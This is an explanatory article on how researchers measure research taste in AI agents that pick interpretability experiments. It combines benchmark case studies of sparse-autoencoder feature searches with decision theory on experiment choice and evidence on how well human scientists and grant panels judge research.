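# Measuring research taste in AI agents that choose interpretability experiments

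## What research taste is and what an interpretability agent has to choose

Research taste is the judgement of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. Since late 2025 several groups have tried to measure it in AI agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools, for instance by running code and reading the results. Some of these agents now do interpretability research, which means examining another model's internal activity to learn how it produces its behaviour. Such an agent can think of far more experiments than its computing budget will cover, so what it learns depends a good deal on which ones it picks.

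### Definitions

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He thinks it is hard to acquire because feedback is slow. Testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher finds out whether an idea was good only a few times a year. His exercises use faster substitutes, such as asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10. These ratings are less reliable than trying the ideas, but a student can collect many more of them. Anyone who builds a taste test for AI faces the same tradeoff between the reliability of judgments and the number they can collect.

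Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses the term more broadly, to mean judgement in every project decision that has no obvious right answer. Parv Mahajan and colleagues adopted this broad sense in *TastyBench*, a December 2025 attempt to test language models for taste, and divided it into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste means choosing a problem and noticing when an anomaly deserves a closer look. Tactical taste means designing experiments that tell hypotheses apart and interpreting ambiguous results.

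Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, list three abilities: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test gives every participant the same problem, so it measures only design and interpretation, which they call experimental taste. Their scheme mostly matches that of Mahajan and colleagues, but the two treat anomalies differently. Mahajan and colleagues count the decision to pursue an odd result as strategic, while a test with a fixed problem can capture that decision only as part of interpreting results.

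### Taste and implementation

In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah distinguishes taste from technique, or execution. He compares technique to the way a chemist handles vials and pipettes. Jaffe and Sherburn contrast taste with implementation, which consists of writing code, debugging it and running the experiments.

A final score mixes the quality of an agent's choices with its skill at carrying them out, so a test of research taste has to measure the two separately. An agent that codes fast and cleanly can try thirty mediocre ideas in the time a clumsy one needs for three, and score well by keeping the best. An agent with a better idea can score badly because a bug in its code leads it to report, wrongly, that the idea failed.

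Jaffe and Sherburn deal with this by splitting the work. The model under test, the Researcher, describes experiments in words and reads reports on them. A second model, the Coder, does all the programming and is the same for every participant, human or machine. Before the Coder starts, a monitor checks that each description leaves it no research decisions to make. This split gives the Researcher only a partial view of what happened. Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that this limited models' performance on machine-learning tasks. It may matter more in interpretability, where much of the evidence is in individual examples that a report could easily leave out.

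### A running case: what makes a model answer in Portuguese

Suppose a model replies in Portuguese and an agent has to find what inside the model caused it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which a model given an English prompt switched to Chinese halfway through its reply. The model's developers ranked its internal features by how strongly each responded to the faulty text, and found a feature for the Chinese language near the top.

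A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. The list at a given layer is the model's activity there. Single numbers in it are hard to read, because one number tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

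h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here h is the model's activity, b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each z is the strength of that direction on the current token. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of nonzero strengths, so only a few directions are active at once. Many of them respond to a recognisable concept, and researchers call these features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released hundreds of such dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. The paper prefers the word "latents", to distinguish the directions an SAE has learned from the concepts the model is thought to use.

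*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) includes the Portuguese question as one of its tasks. The agent must find the best feature for Portuguese among the 131,072 in one dictionary, at layer 9 of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The paper's records of these searches give concrete examples of the choices an agent has to make.

The agent first has to decide which texts to use as probes. A Portuguese sentence about Sunday coffee activates features for coffee, Sundays and first-person narration, as well as any feature for Portuguese. The agent can only tell these features apart by comparing their activations on contrasting texts. In its ninth probe, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol compared three candidate features on six texts. One of them, feature 41424, is the benchmark builders' expert reference, though the agent did not know that.

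| Text | Feature 41424 (reference) | Feature 68458 | Feature 49607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English text about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the Sunday passage | 8.62 | 28.92 | 4.19 |
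| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 0.00 | 5.04 |

On the Sunday passage alone, feature 68458 looks best. The restaurant request rules it out, and the high Galician reading suggests that it responds to something in that particular passage. A probe is worth running when the surviving hypotheses predict different readings. Experimental design theory formalizes this idea as expected information gain, the average amount by which an experiment would reduce uncertainty. The agent also has to choose which languages to compare against. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) tries two baselines for identifying a language's features, the average of the other languages and English alone.

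The table also shows an anomaly in feature 41424, which responds more strongly to English prose about Portuguese than to either passage written in Portuguese. Perhaps the feature represents the idea of Portuguese more than text written in it. An agent could treat this as a nuisance and move on, or decide that it is now the interesting question. Sol moved on and submitted 49607.

The agent next has to choose candidate features. Nobody can inspect 131,072 features one at a time, so the agent asks for those that respond most strongly. Sol began with the top 80 on each of eight Portuguese passages, and feature 49607 appeared in none of the lists. When Sol widened the request to the top 500, it reported the feature on nine of twelve lists. A longer list catches features that are weak but clean, but it also gives the agent more candidates to eliminate. The agent can search only where somebody has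 already trained a dictionary. For the instruction-tuned version of the nine-billion-parameter model, Lieberum and colleagues covered three of the 42 layers.

The evidence so far is correlational. To learn whether a feature causes anything, a researcher has to intervene on it, and there are two common ways to do this.

Steering adds a feature's direction d to the model's activations h while it writes, replacing h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. When Tan and colleagues asked the model to introduce itself, it began "I am Gemma" without steering and "Olá! Eu sou o Gemma" with feature 41424 added. Steering has no effect if α is too small and ruins the text if α is too large. Even at a calibrated strength, the feature that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had picked made the model answer a request for a four-line poem with eleven repetitive lines. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific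 Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that steering a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, can likewise shift the output towards the target language while degrading its quality.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on a clean input that brings out the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not, then copies one component's activity from the corrupted run into the clean run. In the Portuguese case, the inputs could be the same question in Portuguese and in English. If the probability of a Portuguese answer drops after the swap, the component was contributing to it. Repeating this across the model can yield a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task.

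Steering shows that a direction can produce Portuguese, while patching shows whether a component was helping to produce it on this occasion. A feature may pass the steering test even if the model doesn't normally use it. An agent should therefore steer if its goal is to change the output language, but it has more reason to patch if its goal is to explain why the model produced Portuguese. In the benchmark, the agents only write probes, and the evaluator steers with whatever feature they submit.

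Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop. Sol used its eleventh and last probe to test whether feature 49607 responds to running text or merely to Portuguese words. Extending a short thank-you phrase raised the reading from 1.01 to 8.48, while a bare word list scored 2.58, and Sol then submitted the feature. More probing would not have helped every agent. Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible matched sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, and the feature it chose read 3.81 on the Portuguese and 4.50 on the English. It submitted the feature anyway, and steering with it produced no Portuguese. The experiment was well designed but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it, so an agent can show one half of experimental taste without the other within a single investigation.

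### What each step costs

Reading feature strengths takes little compute because the model processes each text only once, in a forward pass. Tan and colleagues let agents send up to 64 texts per request and gave them an hour per task. Across 600 investigations, the agents made 4,873 requests, or about eight each.

Steering takes more compute because the model has to generate text. Evaluating 124 combinations of task and direction took 10,940 replies, or about 88 per combination. Each reply was between 64 and 192 tokens long, and a judge model then had to grade it.

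The compute that patching requires depends on how exact the answer must be. Exhaustive patching takes one forward pass for every connection between components, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts around ten thousand connections in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. It assumes that the effect of a swap grows linearly, which is often false. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), just four components accounted for 80% of the error from attribution patching. More careful gradient methods exist, but *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) calculates that one of them would need 10,240 backward passes per prompt on an eight-billion-parameter model (ten steps for each of 1,024 attention heads), and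 an estimated 25 GPU-days in all. An agent with limited compute might therefore screen with attribution patching and save exact measurements for the components where it is least trustworthy.

Training a new dictionary takes even more compute and storage. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activity vectors in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, training one dictionary for one layer on eight billion tokens takes about a day. Storing the activity took about 100 tebibytes of disk. The full collection of dictionaries took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

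### Ways to measure taste, and why interpretability is a hard case

Researchers can measure taste in three main ways. The first is to check agreement with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals and compares their answers with those of experienced researchers. The second is to test how accurately a model ranks or forecasts results, by giving it descriptions of experiments or papers and asking which did better, or by how much. The third is to measure how much an agent achieves per unit of compute. If an agent needs 10 GPU hours to reach a score that an expert needed 20 to reach, its compute multiplier is two.

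Forecasting needs an outcome to forecast, and a compute multiplier needs a score that both sides accept. Interpretability experiments seldom provide either. For example, the benchmark grades features on how prominent they are in the dictionary, how well they separate Portuguese from other text, and how well they steer. Sol's submission, feature 49607, scored 3.97, 100 and 88.75, for an average of 64. The reference feature scored 100, 100 and 85, for an average of 95. But Sol's feature scored higher on steering, the measure closest to the question of what makes the model answer in Portuguese. Its prominence score is also less bad than it sounds, since its average rank was about 643rd out of 131,072, against 13th for the reference. The reference feature's perfect separation score is less solid than it looks, because the benchmark's builders selected the feature using the same evaluation texts,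 and on Sol's own probe it responded more strongly to an English passage than to the Portuguese ones.

The difficulty is not limited to one benchmark. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of quality for an SAE or its features. Baig and colleagues make a similar point about safety research generally, using the example that detecting deception depends on attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with a fast, clean score. When they withheld the scoring rule on four of those tasks, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. In those runs, the models nearly always built their own evaluation sets. An interpretability agent is usually in that position from the start, because it has to decide what would count as an answer before it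 can tell whether an experiment has brought it closer to one.

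## The theory of choosing experiments under a budget

To judge an agent's choice of experiments, it helps to know what a perfect chooser would have picked with the same knowledge and budget. Since 1879, philosophers, statisticians and economists have each solved part of the problem of working that out.

### Value for money

In his short "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research", the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asked how to spend a fixed amount of money, time and energy to add the most valuable knowledge. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) explains his answer, which was to divide the resources so that the last unit spent on each problem brings the same benefit. If another hour on problem A would be worth more than another hour on problem B, the researcher should move an hour from B to A, and repeat this until the two are equal.

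Peirce called the ratio of utility to cost a problem's urgency. In his formula, doubling the value of the answer or halving the cost doubles the urgency, while doubling the researcher's uncertainty multiplies it by between 8 and 16. Later refinements on a question cost more and teach less than early work, so Peirce wanted new problems to take priority until their urgency fell to that of the old ones.

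Peirce measured uncertainty as the probable error of a quantity, such as the period of a pendulum. An agent testing which of two explanations is right has no probable error to reduce, so it needs a measure of uncertainty that applies to hypotheses.

### Expected information gain

The statistician Dennis Lindley supplied one in 1956, building on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty about them, in bits, is

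H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. The expected information gain of an experiment is then

gain = H(now) − [P(result 1) × H(after result 1) + P(result 2) × H(after result 2) + …]

The researcher can calculate this before running any experiment by updating the probabilities with Bayes' rule for each possible result, then weighting each result by how likely it is.

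Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are two hypotheses about the model that answers in Portuguese. H1, that a single direction in the model's activity causes the behaviour, has probability 0.6. H2, that many components cause it together, has probability 0.4. The agent can choose among three experiments. It can run an ablation, switching the direction off to see whether the Portuguese disappears. It can train a new SAE and look for one clean feature. Or it can train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the language from the model's activity.

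| Experiment | Cost (GPU hours) | Chance of a positive result under H1 | Under H2 | Expected gain (bits) | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| New SAE | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Linear probe | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The ablation comes out positive with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A positive result raises the probability of H1 from 60% to 87%, and a negative one lowers it to 16%. The uncertainty starts at 0.97 bits and falls to 0.55 after a positive result or 0.63 after a negative one, for a weighted average of 0.58. The ablation therefore reduces uncertainty by 0.39 bits on average.

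The probe uses the least of the budget and will probably give a positive result, but that result is equally likely under both hypotheses. An agent that favors positive results will tend to choose the probe and learn nothing about which hypothesis is true.

### How the budget changes the choice

Suppose the agent can run each experiment at most once. With less than two hours, it has time only for the probe, which isn't worth running, so it should run nothing. With at least two hours but less than ten, it should run the ablation. With at least ten but less than twelve, it should train the SAE, even though the ablation gives nearly three times as many bits per hour. An agent with eleven hours that always picks the experiment with the most bits per hour will run the ablation first, which leaves nine hours, too few to train the SAE. It ends with 0.39 bits instead of the 0.69 it would have gained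 from the SAE.

With twelve hours, the agent can run both experiments and gain 0.77 bits, if their errors are independent. The separate gains add up to 1.08 bits, more than the initial uncertainty of 0.97 bits, because the first experiment already reveals much of what the second would. If 80% confidence is enough, the agent can run the ablation first and stop there whatever the result, since a negative result leaves H2 at 84%. If it needs 95%, it also has to train the SAE, and the two experiments together reach that level only about 82% of the time.

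The SAE's lead in total bits depends on the assumption that the agent can't usefully repeat the ablation. If it could run three ablations with independent errors, it would gain 0.72 bits in six hours and have no reason to train an SAE. In his work on physical measurement, Peirce separated accidental error, which averages out over many observations, from constant error, which doesn't. If an ablation misleads because another component takes over from the one the agent switched off, repeating it on new prompts may reproduce the mistake. To choose well, the agent therefore has to know how its methods fail as well as how often, and that knowledge is a large part of experimental taste.

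### When only the best find counts

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to decide between explanations. It needs one good thing, such as the best feature to submit, and it keeps only the best of what it finds. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this version of the problem. Each option is a closed box with an unknown value V and a known cost of opening. Its reservation value r is the solution to

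E[max(V − r, 0)] = cost

r is the value of a prize already in hand at which opening the box would exactly break even. The searcher should open the closed box with the highest r, and stop once the best prize found so far is worth more than the r of every box still closed.

The best option to try first can be the one that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing. Without the waiting times and interest in his version, alpha alone is worth 62.5 on average after costs and omega alone only 28. But alpha's reservation value is 70 and omega's is 140, so the company should try omega first. If omega succeeds, the company stops searching and avoids the cost of alpha. If it starts with alpha,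 omega is still worth trying even after the good result. Starting with omega yields 78 on average, and starting with alpha yields 75.

If the company can afford only one project, it should choose alpha. Weitzman notes that his rule does not hold when the searcher can open only some of the boxes, so the best first experiment also depends on the budget.

The right first choice in the example fails four times in five, so a test of research taste that counted how many of an agent's chosen experiments succeeded would penalize an agent for following the optimal rule.

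Weitzman assumed that the boxes are independent, but in a search for features, a single contrast text can rule out dozens of candidates at once. He thought it plausible that a searcher should favour boxes that provide information about the others, though he saw no simple rule for doing so except in elementary cases. He also left out the option of abandoning a project halfway, which an agent can do whenever a training run starts to look hopeless.

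### What the calculation leaves out

The numbers in the worked example came from outside the theory. Someone had to think of H1 and H2 and assign H1 a probability of 0.6. If the agent had been 95% sure of H1, the expected information gain would have been 0.09 bits for the same ablation and 0.17 bits for the SAE. Two agents with equally good judgement about experiments can therefore disagree because they hold different beliefs about the model. To distinguish bad taste from an unusual prior, a test would have to record the agent's probabilities as well as its choice.

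The list of hypotheses also limits what the theory can count as learning. Neither H1 nor H2 accounts for an anomaly such as feature 41424's strong response to English prose about Portuguese. Even the worthless probe might justify its half hour if the list included a third hypothesis, that this layer carries no information about the language at all. The usual formula assigns no value to discovering that the list was incomplete, although noticing such gaps is much of what people mean by taste.

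The calculation also omits a result's value to other people. In the later remarks printed as *Economy of Research*, Peirce observed that a finding is worth more if it opens the way to further findings, and that its extra worth depends on how much work it spares later researchers. An ablation answers one question about one model, but a trained SAE can serve everyone who studies that layer, so spending ten hours to train one may be justified even if the agent's own question needed only two. Measuring results in bits also ignores their importance. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) note that every null result in every laboratory is a truth about the world, but scientists want significant truths, so someone has to judge significance before any calculation can start.

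Finally, an experiment can provide a lot of information without helping anyone make a decision. Suppose the developers want to stop the unwanted Portuguese. They can suppress the direction, which takes three hours and works only under H1, or retrain the model, which takes thirty hours and always works. Trying suppression first saves time on average if H1 is more than 10% likely. The ablation would provide 0.39 bits of information, but it would leave H1 at least 16% likely whatever the result, so it could not change their choice. The SAE could lower H1 to 7%, in which case they would skip suppression and avoid a likely failure. But the SAE takes ten hours of compute and would save only about twenty minutes on average. The developers should therefore try suppression without running either experiment.

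Lindley designed his measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, and he knowingly left decisions aside. DeGroot argued in *Changes in Utility as Information* that the line between information measures with and without a utility function is less sharp than it looks. For instance, information in bits is what matters to someone whose reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. That is a reasonable goal for a forecaster, but not for a team trying to repair a model. Even statisticians don't seem to agree universally on what counts as a valid measure, as Ginebra (2007) remarks in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*. There is no neutral ideal chooser to compare an agent with until someone specifies what the experiments are for.

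### Why a group should spread its bets

So far we have considered only one agent choosing experiments. If ten agents work through the same table, all ten will run the same experiment, which can be a mistake even when each has reasoned correctly.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the problem with the example of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. Everyone agrees that X-ray crystallography is more likely to succeed than building models by guesswork, so every chemist takes up crystallography, and they "are still working on the problem." If there were ten chemists, moving one to model-building would lose little, because nine would still be doing crystallography, and it would add a new chance of success.

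In one version of his model, n workers on a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most the method could ever deliver and k is how quickly it responds to effort. If N workers choose between two methods that can't both succeed, the best number to put on the first is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With ten agents, p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.3, the formula assigns 6.2 agents to the better method. The group succeeds 57% of the time if all ten use that method, and 71% of the time if six use it and four use the worse one. A test that scored each agent separately on whether it chose the best method would mark those four wrong.

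Peirce remarked that when researchers are after personal distinction, "the economics of the problem are entirely different". Kitcher showed that this motive can help the group. Suppose the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will leave the crowded method for the other, where they would compete with fewer people. With the numbers above, they settle at eight and two, and the group succeeds 68% of the time, more often than ten high-minded chemists would. The mechanism can fail when a method needs a critical mass of workers, because nobody gains by being the first to switch to it. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once may solve this.

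Kitcher also considers rival theories, which are closer to H1 and H2. If the theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂, splitting the group is the better choice when p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁. Here p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it, u₂ is the value of settling the question after a split, and u₁ is the value of everyone having backed the true theory from the start. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the left side has to exceed only a fifth of u₁. For interpretability, the weak point is p, because Kitcher assumes that a theory that overcomes all its anomalies is correct. Two teams of agents could each produce a coherent explanation of the Portuguese, with no experiment that everyone accepts as deciding between them, and the split would then have achieved very little.

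Weisberg and Muldoon object that models like Kitcher's suit competitions to find a single answer, whereas most research has no fixed endpoint. They simulated scientists moving across a grid of 10,201 possible approaches with two peaks of significance. "Followers" moved towards approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. Groups of ten followers never found both peaks, while groups of ten mavericks did in 99% of runs. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of significant approaches explored from 17% to 28%.

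Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the followers had been moving in circles. Once the code was fixed, ten followers found both peaks in 79% of runs, against 75% for ten mavericks, and the followers explored no more when mavericks joined them. Scientists who ignored one another and climbed whatever hill they were on did better than either group. Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, where the value of one choice depends on many others, and found that copying a colleague's improvement could do harm there. Whether a division of labour helps depends on the shape of the landscape, which researchers don't know in advance. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the original result to implausible modelling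 choices and presents a different landscape on which a mix of explorers and followers does help, with one restriction.

Zollman's objection is that sharing results can lead a community to abandon the better theory. In his models, each scientist tests whichever theory currently looks better and shares the results. If chance results make the better theory look worse and everyone sees them at once, everyone drops it, and no one collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it reaches the right answer more slowly. In a 2010 paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he noted that extreme starting beliefs can also keep a group diverse, but that combining them with restricted information makes the disagreement last too long.

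*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that this finding is not robust to changes in the model's parameters, and it calls reduced communication a poor recommendation. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) adds that the mechanisms that keep a community diverse can also stop it from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. Kitcher's argument for splitting a group across methods requires only diminishing returns, so a laboratory running ten agents has a stronger reason to start them on different methods than to hide their results from one another.

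## How well human scientists choose experiments

Theory can rank experiments only after someone supplies the hypotheses and their probabilities, and nobody has those for a whole research field. In practice, people who test an agent's taste compare it with human scientists, so it matters how well those scientists choose experiments. The data on this come from biomedicine, physics, grant panels and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. None of the data concern interpretability researchers, and NeurIPS is the closest of these sources to interpretability.

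### Cautious choices in biomedicine

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied which chemicals biomedical scientists choose to investigate together. They built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article. Each new article could repeat a known link, link two known chemicals for the first time, or introduce a new chemical.

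| Type of choice | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Average citations per article | Break-even chance of success, relative to a known pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pair | 85.8% | 8.38 | 100% |
| New pair | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% |
| New chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% |

These shares hardly changed over 25 years, although the ratio of untried pairs to known ones rose from 22 to 1 in 1983 to 188 to 1 in 2008.

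The last column shows when a risk is worth taking for a scientist who wants as many citations as possible. Articles on new pairs receive more citations on average, but the averages include only projects that led to a publication. Since 8.38/11.00 is 0.76, a new pair yields more expected citations only if it is more than 76% as likely to succeed as a known one. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed that often, so they think caution usually brings more citations. They could not check this because failed projects leave no abstracts. They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had made risky choices more often than other scientists, and they suggest that scientists take risks in the hope of such recognition. But a sample of winners leaves out everyone who took risks and failed. Agents are easier to study in this respect because their logs can include every failed experiment.

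Scientists tend to choose experiments close to what is already known, which may be good for their careers but bad for science. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, treated research as a sequence of experiments that uncovers a network of molecules. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), they tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and measured efficiency by, for example, how many experiments it took to uncover critical new knowledge. Real scientists concentrated on well-studied, central molecules and grew more conservative as their field aged, while the efficient strategies became riskier over time and looked for more distant connections. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* also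 finds that scientists connect only a small share of the available facts, and do so faster when the facts started out close together in the citation network.

Links between molecules are a crude record of what a scientist chose, because a scientist may study a familiar pair to address an entirely new question. Rzhetsky and colleagues also identified the efficient strategies with hindsight, while a working scientist has to pick one before seeing the network. Still, the evidence suggests that published choices are a poor guide to what would help a field most. An agent that learned to imitate them would probably learn scientists' caution as well as their judgement.

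### Skill and luck in careers

If some scientists have better judgement than others, they should do better consistently. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, looked for such a lasting difference among 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. Judged by citations in the ten years after publication, a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. For example, Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

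Their model of a paper's impact is

citations = Q × p

Each scientist has one value of Q, which stays the same for their whole career. The other factor, p, is luck, drawn separately for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, the variance was 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, so Q accounted for about 18% of the variation between individual papers.

These variances determine how many papers it takes to tell two physicists apart. Suppose one is a standard deviation above the other in log Q, which means about 1.6 times as many citations for the same luck. If we compare one paper from each, the physicist with the higher Q has more citations 63% of the time. If we compare average log citations over ten papers each, that rises to 86%, and with twenty it is 93%. Sinatra and colleagues report an error below 10% in estimates of Q after 20 papers. The variances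 suggest an error nearer 20%, but Sinatra and colleagues may define error differently. An agent's results may be less noisy than citations, but a test with only a handful of problems would probably still have trouble telling two agents apart. Agents can, however, work on dozens of problems without taking decades.

Q seems to stay stable over a scientist's career. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of the career by no more than chance would produce. Q was also a better indicator of who had won a Nobel Prize than total citations were.

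It is much less clear what Q measures. The model treats the choice of project as luck and Q as what the scientist makes of the project, but the data contain only citation counts. A physicist who kept choosing promising problems would also get a high Q, and so might one with ordinary taste but excellent technique. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know where Q comes from, and they list education, institution, field size and gender among the possible influences. Their main sample also leaves out everyone who quit research early.

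In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) argues that the pattern requires no talent. In his simulation, scientists copy citations from recent papers, favoring authors who are already well cited. He gave 1,000 identical scientists 25 papers each. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations had gone to papers at random, the chance of this would have been about 0.2%. Simkin also found an error in the luck-only prediction that Sinatra and colleagues had used for comparison. On his simulated data, the corrected prediction came much closer to the Q-model's, though the Q-model still fitted better.

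There is good evidence that scientists copy citations. Simkin cites studies of repeated misprints, which imply that scientists copy about 80% of their references from other papers' lists. A made-up reference in a publisher's formatting template was cited 400 times. Citations follow merit only to some extent. Only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, appear on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, but Simkin points out that this share (27%) is far higher than the 0.93% of all mathematicians who appear on it. His model shows only that reputation could produce a stable Q.

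*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fits the Q-model to careers outside science and reports consistent results. Simkin expects his mechanism to work for writers and musicians too, so this doesn't settle the dispute. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts the model's comparisons between scientists but finds that a constant Q can't describe how impact changes within a career.

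Citations probably reflect execution, reputation and fashion as well as judgement. In a taste test, an agent may predict which of two papers will be cited more by recognising a famous author or a popular topic. Hiding the authors' names would remove only the first cue.

### What grant scores predict

Grant review is a more direct test of judgement, because reviewers score a proposal before the work begins. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of about 130,000 funded grants. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse led, on average, to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer highly cited papers and 14% fewer patents. The analysis adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, so the reviewers seem to have learned something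 from the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the score identified the more-cited one only 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

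Both findings can be true, because the average effect is substantial but individual grants vary enormously. In the restricted sample, each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so ten points went with 96 fewer. The median grant earned about 128. A funder that chooses thousands of grants can gain a lot from such a signal, but someone choosing between two good proposals gains almost nothing. Distinguishing a judge who is right 54% of the time from one who is guessing would take about 1,200 such pairs, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A benchmark with a hundred pairs of strong proposals would probably fail to detect judgement as good as an NIH panel's.

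Even the modest link between scores and citations may not come entirely from reviewers' foresight. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* finds nearly all of it in the top 2% of scores and suggests it may be due to the Matthew effect, in which established scientists attract both good scores and citations because they are established. On the other hand, both analyses leave out proposals that the NIH turned down, so they can't show how well reviewers recognise bad ideas, which may be the easier part of the job.

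### How often reviewers agree

Scores predict so little partly because they depend on who does the scoring. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. Slides on this work from NIH (2017) report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After the panels discussed the applications, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so each panel reached a consensus that the others did not share. If the experts behind a benchmark settle their answers by discussion, their agreement will therefore exaggerate how reliable the answers are, unless a second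 group independently judges the same items.

These applications were unusually hard to tell apart. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, all of them eventually won funding, some immediately and the rest after revision. But agreement among reviewers was also low when 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had never been funded.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability. The average intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications, ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the disagreement, so training or replacing reviewers would probably not help much. Earlier studies found lower correlations for single reviewers,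 between 0.17 and 0.37. At those values, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

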